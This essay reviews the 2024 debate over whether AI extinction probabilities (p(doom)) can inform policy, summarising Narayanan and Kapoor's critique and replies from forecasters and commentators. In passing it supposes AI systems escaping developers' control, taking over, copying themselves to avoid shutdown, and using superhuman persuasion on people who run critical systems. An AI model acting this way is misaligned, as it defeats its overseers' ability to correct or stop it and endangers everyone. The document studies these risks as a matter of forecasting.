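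They don't discuss another common method, which is to divide the path to catastrophe into stages, estimate the chance of each given the ones before, and multiply. This does address loss of control, and a sceptic can see where the number came from. It also magnifies disagreement. Suppose two people divide the risk into six stages, and one gives each stage a 30% chance while the other gives each 70%. Neither estimate is extreme, but the totals are about 0.07% and 12%, which differ by a factor of more than 160.

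The stages are also easy to get wrong. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and put each at 50%, which multiplies to just under 2%. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was neglecting how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably strong enough to survive the later ones. Splitting an estimate into stages makes it easier to explain and lets a reader dispute each step, but the steps still involve guesswork, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

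### Personal judgement

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that calling an estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it, because a good estimate must still be based on past cases or some idea of how the world works, even if the forecaster can't put the reasoning into words.

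Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from the 2022 tournament. The AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. The two groups' medians were much closer together, but the wide range still shows that many of these careful, well-informed people were badly wrong, and an official can't tell from it which ones. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a second tournament, or different wording, might have produced different answers.

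titotal gives a reason to expect such a spread. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania can still rule out 20 billion and probably ten thousand, which limits how wrong they can be. An extinction probability has no such lower limit. A forecaster who is sure that the risk is "tiny" may mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and nothing they know about the world will make the second figure look absurd.

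The tournament's report also includes the participants' reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models in them, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Participants speculated that AI might use superhuman persuasion on the people who run critical systems, accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet so that computers run faster, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they think anyone could do it, and that a talent for forecasting elections gives nobody special insight into it.

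Narayanan and Kapoor's last point against judgement starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that people assessing a risk must allow for errors in their own assessment. They agree, and infer that the final number must always be a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. But the same is true of estimates of asteroid risk, which they accept, so a little guesswork can't be enough to disqualify a number. The problem with estimates of AI risk is that they are nearly all guesswork.

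### Records and bias

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still ask for trust on the strength of past success. Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why this doesn't work for extinction:

- **Dissimilar questions.** If someone with a superb record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Skill at one kind of question need not carry over to a very different kind.
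- **Rare events.** A forecaster can score well on everyday questions while exaggerating very small risks many times over, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation it could take a hundred million forecasts or more to expose the fault.
- **Long waits.** Reciprocal scoring gets round the delay before anyone can score a forecast for 2100, and they accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It doesn't help with the other two problems.

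They also expect reciprocal scoring to work less well in future. Participants in a new tournament could start from the last one's published medians, since everyone else would probably do the same. Their estimates might then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

Averaging many opinions won't help either if everyone errs in the same direction, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do. They say people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Anyone who expects such large effects can reasonably think that some will be terrible. In the smaller community of people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research led by Shazeda Ahmed on how that community forms its beliefs, and conclude that outsiders need not defer to its views on AI safety, though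 they shouldn't reject a view merely for being unorthodox. Forecasters overlap heavily with the effective altruism community. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules give an unsure forecaster reason to choose the higher end of their range.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how far any of them moves an estimate. The suspicion about forecasters fits the tournament rather poorly, since few of its superforecasters had ties to effective altruism and their median estimate was well below the experts'.

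A better argument is that people inflate their estimates by trying to be modest. Someone who treats ignorance as a reason to stay above a few per cent will overestimate almost every rare event. titotal imagines Ed, who is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high.

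Biases can also lower an estimate. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid distressing information, and titotal lists both tendencies among the reasons estimates vary so much. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons less persuasive and leave them out of the discussion. They explain that people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions on freedom and so must answer concerns about exaggeration: "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric." Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used those to argue for restrictive policies.

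This rule about who must justify a restriction follows from their view of legitimacy, but it can't support the claim that the estimates are too high. Someone who looks only for errors in one direction can't know whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

If officials must use somebody's estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose those of the superforecasters over those of the AI experts, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That preference has since lost some support, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

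### From a small number to a drastic policy

Narayanan and Kapoor say that whether it matters if officials believe in a risk of 1% or 0.01% depends on what they do with the number. The principled method is to maximise expected utility. An analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy, and chooses the policy with the highest total.

With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that took such a figure at face value would have to multiply its spending on AI risk many times over and consider stopping AI development. Some people also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, perhaps including simulated ones, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny probability outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare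 this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

For this calculation, Narayanan and Kapoor's most important criticism is their claim that no forecasting record can show whether an estimate is wrong by a factor of several thousand. Replacing the 1% with the superforecasters' 0.38% still leaves about 30 million expected deaths, so their preference for superforecasters would hardly soften the policy. At a probability of one in a million, expected deaths fall to 8,000. An official who uses this calculation therefore needs to know whether the estimates are that far off.

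In practice, officials may not use the estimates to calculate anything. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times higher than they would expect of an optimist. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people say plainly that some experts are worried, if that is all they want to convey. They praise the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* for doing this, though they strongly disagree with it.

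### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

The essay's argument is narrower than its title might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to estimating extinction risk as an academic activity, and they think the estimates may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but say that policymakers are responsible for not misusing the results.

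They do ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, so that officials can judge whether the forecasts are well justified. They cite the 2022 tournament as a model of openness, though they wouldn't use its numbers. They are much more critical of surveys that collect researchers' opinions and report a combined result, and think policymakers should ignore them.

They also allow that better evidence could make extinction estimates usable one day, though they don't expect it soon. They say current estimates do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three dimensions of confidence, because the evidence is weak and reasonable opinions vary widely.

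The objections apply less to forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a test of ability or effects on the economy. These events happen fairly often, so a forecaster can build a relevant track record. The policies that depend on these forecasts also tend to be less drastic. Preparing for job losses, for example, doesn't require a justification that would satisfy every reasonable person.

Milestones are hard to define. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people had together given a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think exam results are poor evidence about whether AI can replace workers, let alone about extinction. They would prefer forecasts of changes in the labour market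 or of military spending on AI, and studies of how AI assistance changes the way people work.

They concede that if they believed the 96% applied to human-level intelligence in a fuller sense, they would support making the safe transition to such AI a global priority. A forecast about capabilities could therefore change their minds about policy without anyone estimating the chance of extinction.

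### Their advice to governments

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also recommend a policymaking process that responds faster to new evidence. This fits their view of legitimacy. If a policy is worth having at any level of risk, people with very different p(doom)s all have a reason to accept it, and nobody has to settle whose number is right.

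Narayanan and Kapoor also tell governments to reject policies that would be attractive only if the risk were urgent and serious, especially restrictions on AI development. This advice goes further than the conclusion that the numbers are too unreliable to use. Someone could discard every estimate of p(doom) and still favour a restriction, either for other reasons or because they think an unknown risk of this size calls for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor can rule out that position only by relying on their view that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the restriction, and by applying it to arguments without numbers as well.

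In a June 2023 post listed in *AI policy*, their newsletter's archive on the subject, Narayanan and Kapoor called licensing neither feasible nor effective against AI risks. In the 2024 essay they go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They left the argument for that claim, and the policies they would adopt instead, to later essays in the series.

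## The first replies from forecasters, rationalists and readers, August 2024

Readers left about 40 comments under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and a podcast host and a forecaster published longer replies in August 2024. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have replied in the comments, so their best answers have to come from their earlier writing.

### Uncertainty in both directions

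Several readers objected to the claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of them, Aryeh Englander, accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and that no reference class is very useful. But Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Englander concluded only that the case against restricting AI was no clearer than the case for it.

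Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this with their burden-of-proof rule, under which a government should start with no restrictions. But a rule about who has to make the case doesn't support a prediction about what restrictions would do.

Narayanan and Kapoor can predict that restrictions make extinction more likely without contradicting themselves, just as a householder can know that a lock makes burglary less likely without knowing how likely burglary is. But the householder knows roughly how burglars get in. Knowing that restrictions make extinction more likely requires a fairly good idea of how AI might cause it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has a reliable theory of that. They had promised to give their argument in a later essay, so readers could not yet check it.

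Englander also questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, asking whether the policies should also do good if the risk is high. The two tests can favour different policies. Suppose a safety measure costs very little and its only benefit is to halve the chance of extinction. It fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because even a small cost is a waste if the risk is negligible. Fire insurance is also a waste if the house is never going to burn down, but people are right to buy it. A government that applied the test strictly would be basing its decision on the lowest estimate without knowing that it was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor can use the burden of proof to defend the test for a licensing law, but this defence is weaker for a research grant, which limits nobody's freedom beyond the tax that pays for it.

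One reader replied to Englander that restricting or stopping AI might also have enormous downsides, which nobody seemed to be considering. This is a fair point, and it makes the decision harder for both sides.

Another reader put the risk at perhaps one in 10,000 but still thought the essay too relaxed. The reader answered the essay's example of an alien landing with a different alien story, probably from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, people receive very reliable but vague information that aliens will arrive in 20 years. They have no reference class for the event and hardly any theory of what the aliens will do, but the reader thought it would be absurd to tell them not to worry. If there were a reasonable way to influence the aliens' values, the reader would happily spend 0.5% of US GDP on it.

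I think this is a good argument against treating the lack of past cases and theory as a reason to do nothing. It assumes that the aliens are definitely coming, though, and people disagree about whether superintelligent AI is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat human-level AI as a global priority if they expected it soon, so they accept something close to the argument. Much of their disagreement with this reader is therefore about what AI will be able to do.

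The same reader explained the one in 10,000, which is more than most people do. It began with five stages, each assuming the ones before:

- someone builds human-level AI this century (95%)
- developers build powerful AI agents before controlling them becomes easy (65%)
- their attempts at control fail (20%)
- the resulting AI is capable of taking over (50%)
- no well-behaved AI stops it (15%)

The probabilities of the five stages multiply to just under 1%. The reader then lowered the figure about a hundredfold because the worry resembles the thinking of doomsday cults and because detailed predictions about the distant future usually fail. Those two rules of thumb reduced the estimate about as much as all five stages together. Another commenter objected that even if each route to disaster is unlikely, there are many routes and many companies. The exchange illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's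 complaint, because the final number depends mostly on how much one trusts a general suspicion.

One reader raised a harder case for the essay, a comparison with nuclear war. The reader imagined that a large part of the national security community put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in 2025 at around 5%. The reader thought that every argument in the essay would apply to this figure, but that officials would be foolish to dismiss it as unscientific.

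Not every argument against AI extinction probabilities would apply to a 5% forecast that Russia will use a nuclear weapon by the end of 2025. Anyone could score the forecast when that date passed, and the experts could draw on decades of nuclear crises and on intelligence about Russian forces. Officials would mostly respond with diplomacy and military planning, which restrict the public less than a ban on a technology. But nobody has a theory that produces 5%, and states have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so the experts would be relying largely on judgement. If a government may act on that judgement, it doesn't always need a number that the forecaster can justify to every reasonable sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the government is really acting on the experts' worry, which the experts could express without a number.

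### The charge of bad Bayesian reasoning

Liron Shapira (2024) made a more sweeping complaint in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, the 5 August episode of Doom Debates, a podcast he hosts about the danger of extinction from AI. He went point by point through an interview with Kapoor, Machine Learning Street Talk's *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?* (2024), released on 28 July. He thought the essay contributed nothing except an example of a common failure, "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". The longest parts of the episode are about the comparison with asteroids (12 minutes) and frequentism (10 minutes). Shapira also covers the 2022 tournament, Pascal's wager and the continuing progress of AI.

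Bayesian epistemology is the view that people's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and that people should revise them with Bayes' rule when they get new evidence. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept subjective probability in principle, so Shapira is wrong if his charge is that they think one-off events can't have probabilities. He even recommends the same Scott Alexander post that they recommend to their readers. That November, in *is p doom meaningful*, he debated Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who do object to Bayesian epistemology.

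Bayes' rule also helps to explain Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasts of extinction from AI mostly reflect the beliefs people started with. Suppose two people put the risk at 0.1% and 25%, roughly where the sceptics and the concerned participants began in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project. They then learn something that they agree is ten times more probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it is not. The sceptic should move to about 1% and the other person to about 77%. Both have followed the rule, but the ratio between their odds is still about 330. Their estimates will end up close together only if they see a great deal of strong evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that there is little such evidence about extinction from AI.

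Bayes' rule is a method for revising one's own beliefs, not for deciding when a government may restrict people's freedom. Two good Bayesians could disagree about whether forecasters must be able to justify their beliefs to a sceptic before officials act on them, because that is a question of political philosophy.

Bayesians have a better objection to the claim that forecasters without past cases or a theory can only make up a number. Officials who ignore the number still have to decide what to do, and as one reader commented under the essay, any ranking of policies reflects a judgement about likelihood, even if the official claims to be uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this objection only where one policy is best across the whole range of estimates.

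Another reader thought Narayanan and Kapoor were right to distrust single estimates but had missed a more careful Bayesian method. An analyst would write down probability distributions for every assumption and for how the assumptions are related, then vary them to see which most affect the answer. Without data, the model would consist entirely of stated opinions. Officials could use it to see what the disagreement depended on, but not to learn which opinions were right. Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object, since they ask forecasters to explain their reasoning.

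Shapira uses p(doom) to find out roughly where someone stands, which requires far less accuracy than a cost-benefit calculation. He asks for the number because many people give something like 0.1%, and he finds that their views on policy often follow from that. He doesn't seem to value precision for its own sake, and has conceded elsewhere that if everyone put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, debating whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste.

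### Hickman on words and numbers

Molly Hickman (2024) wrote the most detailed reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 August. Hickman was a product manager at Metaculus and had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, but she was speaking for herself. She argues that probabilities for unprecedented events are useful, including to policymakers, but takes no position on what governments should do about AI.

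Like Alexander, she begins by pointing out that words for likelihood are vague, and she reproduces a chart of what 23 NATO officers thought various phrases meant. She adds that Narayanan and Kapoor describe a risk as "negligible". They say only that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, not that the risk from AI is negligible. But it's still reasonable to ask how small a "negligible" risk is.

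Narayanan and Kapoor also use a number when they want to be clear about something similar. They remark that Lina Khan's 15% was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%, or one in 7,000. Their comparison with Pascal's wager also depends on how small the probability is. One reader pointed out that "extremely unlikely" might mean 2% or 0.0001%. Only the smaller figure resembles the wager.

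Their best answer is that people misunderstand numbers too, as Khan seems to have done. A number shows how likely the speaker thinks something is, but the listener still has to know whether that is a lot.

### The cyberattack example

Hickman illustrates the value of numbers with two people who disagree about extinction from AI. The sceptic puts the chance at about one in a million, and the worried person puts it at 10%. They agree that they would be more worried if someone used AI in a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic might move to one in a thousand and the worried person to 10.2%. The worried person's estimate rises proportionally less because they had given the attack an 80% chance, whereas the sceptic had given it only 1%.

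This is a nice way to find out what people disagree about, but the sceptic's numbers are impossible. A person's probability of extinction today has to equal the average of what they would believe after an attack and what they would believe if no attack came, weighted by how likely they think each is:

P(extinction) = P(attack) × P(extinction | attack) + P(no attack) × P(extinction | no attack)

The vertical bar means "given". For the worried person, 0.10 = 0.8 × 0.102 + 0.2 × *x*, so *x* is 0.092. Their estimate should fall to 9.2% if no attack comes, which is sensible. For the sceptic, the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million they gave for extinction by every route. Their probability of extinction without an attack would have to be negative for the sum to work. Someone who starts at one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance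 can't rise above one in 10,000 after it, and can reach that only if they think extinction is impossible without an attack.

Hickman calls the sceptic's change "a 10x update", but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase would have worked in her example, so she probably wrote down the wrong figure. Her footnote to the example cites the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the cruxes that divided its sceptics and concerned participants, but doesn't correct the mismatch.

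Real people's forecasts on one of those cruxes illustrate the same point. The crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that if it happened, they would raise their probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The table compares all these figures, and its last column is calculated from the others.

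| Person | Risk now | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman's sceptic, as written | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% | Below zero |
| The same sceptic with a tenfold increase | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00009% |
| Hickman's worried person | 10% | 80% | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| The Institute's sceptics | 0.1% | about 1% | 1% | 0.09% |

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the slip as support for their claim that handling very small probabilities takes a lot of quantitative training. Hickman had worked at two forecasting organisations and thanked three people for feedback on the post. The only mistake a reader reported in the comments was a repeated paragraph. If all of these people missed the numerical error, a busy official could easily miss it too.

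But readers can see the mistake only because Hickman used numbers. If the sceptic had said that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that an attack would make them "much more worried", nobody could have shown that the two statements conflicted.

The same arithmetic can be used to test very small estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk at one in a million, but on reflection gives the attack a 1% chance and would move to one in a thousand after it. Those answers imply that the risk is already at least one in 100,000. This partly deals with titotal's worry that nothing stops a "tiny" probability from sliding from one in a thousand to one in a billion, because an interviewer can ask about a few possible warning signs and work out the lowest estimate consistent with the answers. The answers are still only judgements, and consistent estimates can still be wrong. The corrected sceptic and the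 worried person are both consistent, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000.

### Forecasts that change

Hickman also denies that the lack of a reference class is a reason not to forecast. She cites a Metaculus article by James Acton, who writes on nuclear weapons. Acton thought forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today was about as hard as forecasting the 2024 US election from only the four elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. He still thought it was worth trying, partly because it makes people ask what would raise the danger, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea.

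Narayanan and Kapoor had said that a repeat of the 2022 tournament might produce different numbers, and they took this as a reason for distrust. Hickman thinks such changes are a strength, because forecasts should change with the news. Her example is a Metaculus question, opened on 11 December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The news was hard to interpret. On 15 December, *Foreign Policy* ran a piece saying that Moscow probably wouldn't move, and the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance of invasion. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and the community gave 45%. Al Jazeera published an article on 9 February saying that Russia would not invade. The community gave 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

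The example shows how a single number can summarise confusing news, and the number moved in the right direction. It is weaker as evidence of accuracy. As late as 28 January the community's 45% had a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50%. One outcome is little evidence of skill either way, and this one is even weaker evidence of a good forecast because Hickman picked the question after she knew the answer.

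Forecasts can also change for reasons unrelated to news. In the Institute's side experiment, the public's estimates changed after people saw a list of rare events. An official can treat a change in the forecast as information only if the organisers asked similar people the same questions each time.

Hickman's strongest point about policy is that governments have to divide their resources between asteroids, climate change and AI. She argues that a solid estimate of a very unlikely disaster is less useful for this than a rich set of speculative arguments about a larger risk. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments must prioritise, but they would reply that nobody has established that the risk from AI is larger. In 2022, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at about a hundred times the risk from natural causes such as asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if the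 AI estimate were more than a hundred times too high, no track record could reveal it. A government that accepts their criticism still has to set budgets for asteroids and AI, and their essay contains little advice on how to do so.

### Track records and warning signs

Hickman wants forecasters to stake their reputations. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, she writes, perhaps people shouldn't trust their claim that AI is all hype. If the Metaculus community is usually right about the pace of progress, it probably understands what drives that progress.

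Narayanan and Kapoor agree about AI milestones, but they object to using the same record to support an estimate of extinction. It is an empirical question whether people who forecast milestones well also forecast extinction well. One difficulty is that the Institute's sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same chance of very powerful AI by 2100, yet their median estimates of risk differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A forecaster could therefore be excellent on capabilities and agree with either group about the risk.

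A short passage near the beginning of Hickman's post is the most useful part for officials. She says that much of the value of forecasting existential risk comes from identifying the precursors to a catastrophe and the scenarios to avoid, and that the details of the distribution of p(doom) matter less. In her view, policymakers should ask how much risk they are willing to accept and what would be most likely to avert disaster.

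That concedes quite a lot to Narayanan and Kapoor, who also prefer forecasts of nearer events and want governments to respond faster to evidence. But it doesn't entirely remove the need for the disputed probability. Suppose a government won't accept more than a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The medians of both the AI experts and the superforecasters in 2022 were above that, so their disagreement wouldn't matter. If the limit is 1%, the experts' 3% is over it and the superforecasters' 0.38% is under it, so the government would still have to decide whom to believe.

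The METR question is a good example of the kind of precursor Hickman has in mind. Karger was disappointed that even the best short-term cruxes were expected to narrow the gap between the two groups so little. One reason is that the sceptics thought the METR finding was very unlikely. If METR or a similar body did report that finding, the sceptics would become ten times more worried, and the concerned group would also raise its estimate more than for any other question. A warning sign that both sides would take seriously is valuable to a government even if they disagree about whether it will appear. The concerned group also said it would become much more worried if two major powers went to war by 2030, perhaps because a war would speed up investment in AI.

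In the comments under her post, one reader agreed that people should set out their models of the world, especially in numbers. Hickman replied that more work on this was coming, and that she didn't think single forecasts were a very good way to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for much the same thing.

### A risk that depends on the response

Hickman mentions that people's estimates vary partly because they disagree about whether governments will intervene. Neither she nor Narayanan and Kapoor discuss how this can mislead officials who are deciding whether to regulate. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 20% without strong regulation and 2% with it. If one thinks there is a 90% chance of strong regulation and the other thinks there is a 10% chance, their overall estimates are 3.8% and 18.2%, even though they agree about what regulation would achieve. If an official sees the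 3.8% and decides that no regulation is needed, both forecasters would then put the risk at 20%, and the 3.8% forecast would be wrong because the official relied on it.

Malcolm Sharpe raised this difficulty in the comments on the essay. To choose a policy, a government needs to know what difference it would make, which usually means comparing it with doing nothing. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. That is the right starting figure, because people who were certain they could deflect any asteroid would put the overall risk near zero, but they would still need to deflect the asteroids. For climate change, analysts can describe a world where nobody tries to cut emissions, since companies have no reason of their own to care about the carbon dioxide they produce.

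Sharpe sees no such starting point for AI, because if nobody does anything, nobody builds AI and there is no risk. To Sharpe, forecasters seem to imagine that AI becomes more capable while no one works on safety, but companies want AI that follows their instructions, because customers won't pay for anything else. Sharpe concludes that probabilities are useless for existential risk from AI.

Another reader replied that people separate safety from function all the time. A factory farmer doesn't want all the cows to die, but nobody concludes that the cows are treated well. In the same way, a company might make its AI reliable enough to sell without making it safe enough to avoid a catastrophe.

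That seems right, and Sharpe's conclusion is also too strong for a different reason. A government can compare two specific policies, such as the present rules and the present rules plus compulsory testing, by asking forecasters for the risk under each, without imagining a world with no safety work. Governments are more likely to pass strict laws after frightening incidents, so the risk could be higher in worlds with strict laws even if the laws help. The government would therefore have to ask forecasters what would happen if it adopted the rule now, with everything else as it is.

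The extinction probabilities usually quoted, including the medians from 2022, don't show how a policy would change the risk, because they combine a view of how dangerous AI is with a guess about how people will respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase existential risk is at least about the effect of policy.

### Karger's case for a shared starting point

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris released on 4 September 2024, Ezra Karger, who commented on a draft of the essay, made a general case for publishing the numbers. He doesn't think forecasts alone can solve such complicated problems, but he argues that decision-makers already rely on them, usually without saying so. Speakers at congressional hearings on AI, for example, assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. If estimates from experts and accurate forecasters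 were published, someone could say that they were much more or less worried than those groups and explain why. Karger says both groups might be wrong, but people would at least have a common starting point.

Karger compares this to inflation forecasting. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked about the US economy regularly since the 1960s, and central bankers follow the answers closely. A similar record for existential risk would show how beliefs changed over time, including beliefs about which policies might work. The comparison is limited because economists can check inflation forecasts against monthly government figures and adjust for the forecasters' mistakes, while a survey of extinction risk could run for decades without anyone learning whether its probability estimates were roughly right.

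A shared starting point can also become the kind of anchor that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in future tournaments. But Karger wants people to use the numbers in arguments, where an anchor does less harm because people can explain why they reject it.

Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events from people, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Karger also says there is less evidence so far that governments benefit from crowds' judgements about world events than from, say, weather forecasts. Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, helps produce an index of retail sales that the bank does use, and its staff can explain exactly how they calculate it from the data.

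Karger's view on this is close to the essay's. Karger says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can describe the mechanisms behind a decision. Karger cites research by Michael Horowitz and colleagues on why US intelligence agencies didn't make crowd forecasts part of their internal reporting, even though the forecasts were accurate. Bureaucracy and poor incentives were partly to blame, since analysts might look foolish for a bad forecast and get no credit for a good one. But senior officials also wanted explanations and weren't ready to act on a number alone, which Karger thinks may have been a good thing.

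## Critics who reject the numbers altogether, 2024

On their podcast *Increments*, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. They think people shouldn't give a unique event such as extinction from AI any probability at all. In 2024 Chugg was a doctoral student in statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, and Masrani was a research scientist in machine learning who had done his doctorate in a laboratory that used Bayesian methods. Both accept probability as a tool for analysing data but object to Bayesian epistemology, as does the physicist David Deutsch in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker.

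The hosts of Increments answered Scott Alexander in episode 69, released on 20 June 2024, five weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They don't defend frequentism, so they can accept much of what Alexander says against it. But they object to his using 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". In the next episode, *and Bayes Bites Back*, the finance journalist Richard Meadows defended Alexander.

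The hosts, Chugg and Masrani, set out their view at greater length in a debate with Liron Shapira, who published it on 8 November 2024. They recorded it before that week's US presidential election and drew several examples from the race. In August, Shapira had complained that Kapoor misunderstood Bayesian reasoning, but Chugg and Masrani understand it well and reject it. They had never heard of Kapoor, so the debate is not a reply to the essay either, though they liked the sound of his view when Shapira described it. In about three hours they barely discussed AI, which they left for a second part.

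### Refusing to give a number

Shapira began by asking Chugg and Masrani for their p(doom). Chugg said that any number he gave would change from day to day and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani said that he never puts numbers on his beliefs, but that he would put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. He also wouldn't say whether the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years was above one in a million.

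Shapira then asked, without using numbers, whether humanity's future looked like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid. When Shapira asked whether he would have said the same at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Masrani said no.

Masrani holds some beliefs about one-off events more strongly than others. He would even rate their strength from one to ten, as patients do in medical questionnaires, but he won't call the rating a probability. The distinction matters because people can put a 70% chance of a disaster straight into a cost-benefit calculation, while nobody would multiply a patient's "seven out of ten" by a sum of money.

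### Bold theories are improbable

Chugg and Masrani take their theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that people learn by guessing how the world works, deriving predictions from the guess and looking for evidence that would refute it. In his view, no amount of favourable evidence proves a theory or makes it probable. A Bayesian considers many hypotheses and adjusts how much weight to give each, while Masrani says he discards a refuted theory unless he finds a reason to revive it.

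His main argument that science doesn't seek high probability has four steps:

1. The content of a statement is everything that follows logically from it.
2. Adding a claim usually adds content. "It is Monday and it is raining" rules out more than "It is Monday".
3. Adding a claim can never raise the probability, because P(A and B) ≤ P(A). A tautology such as "it is raining or it isn't" has a probability of 1 and says nothing about the weather.
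4. Scientists want theories with a great deal of content, such as Einstein's, so they want improbable ones.

If scientists wanted high probability, Masrani says, they could fill their textbooks with tautologies.

He is right that scientists want more from a theory than a high probability, but Bayesians can agree. They can consider a bold theory improbable and still think it the best one to test. Under Bayes' rule, a bold theory also gains more when its prediction succeeds. If a theory predicts a precise result that otherwise had a 1% chance of appearing, and the result appears, the odds on the theory rise a hundredfold. A theory compatible with any result gains nothing. Shapira didn't make this reply in the debate.

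Chugg's harder example was general relativity, which engineers rely on when they design satellites, although physicists know that it fails at very small scales. A Bayesian should be almost certain that the theory is not exactly true, so it's odd to say that engineers trust it because it is probable. Shapira answered that he needs confidence only in the prediction that the satellite will work, and that his would be above 99%. This seems right, and it limits how far the argument about content applies to p(doom). P(doom) is also the probability of an event, and an official who wants to know whether AI will kill everyone doesn't need the answer to come from an interesting theory.

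### Explanations that are hard to vary

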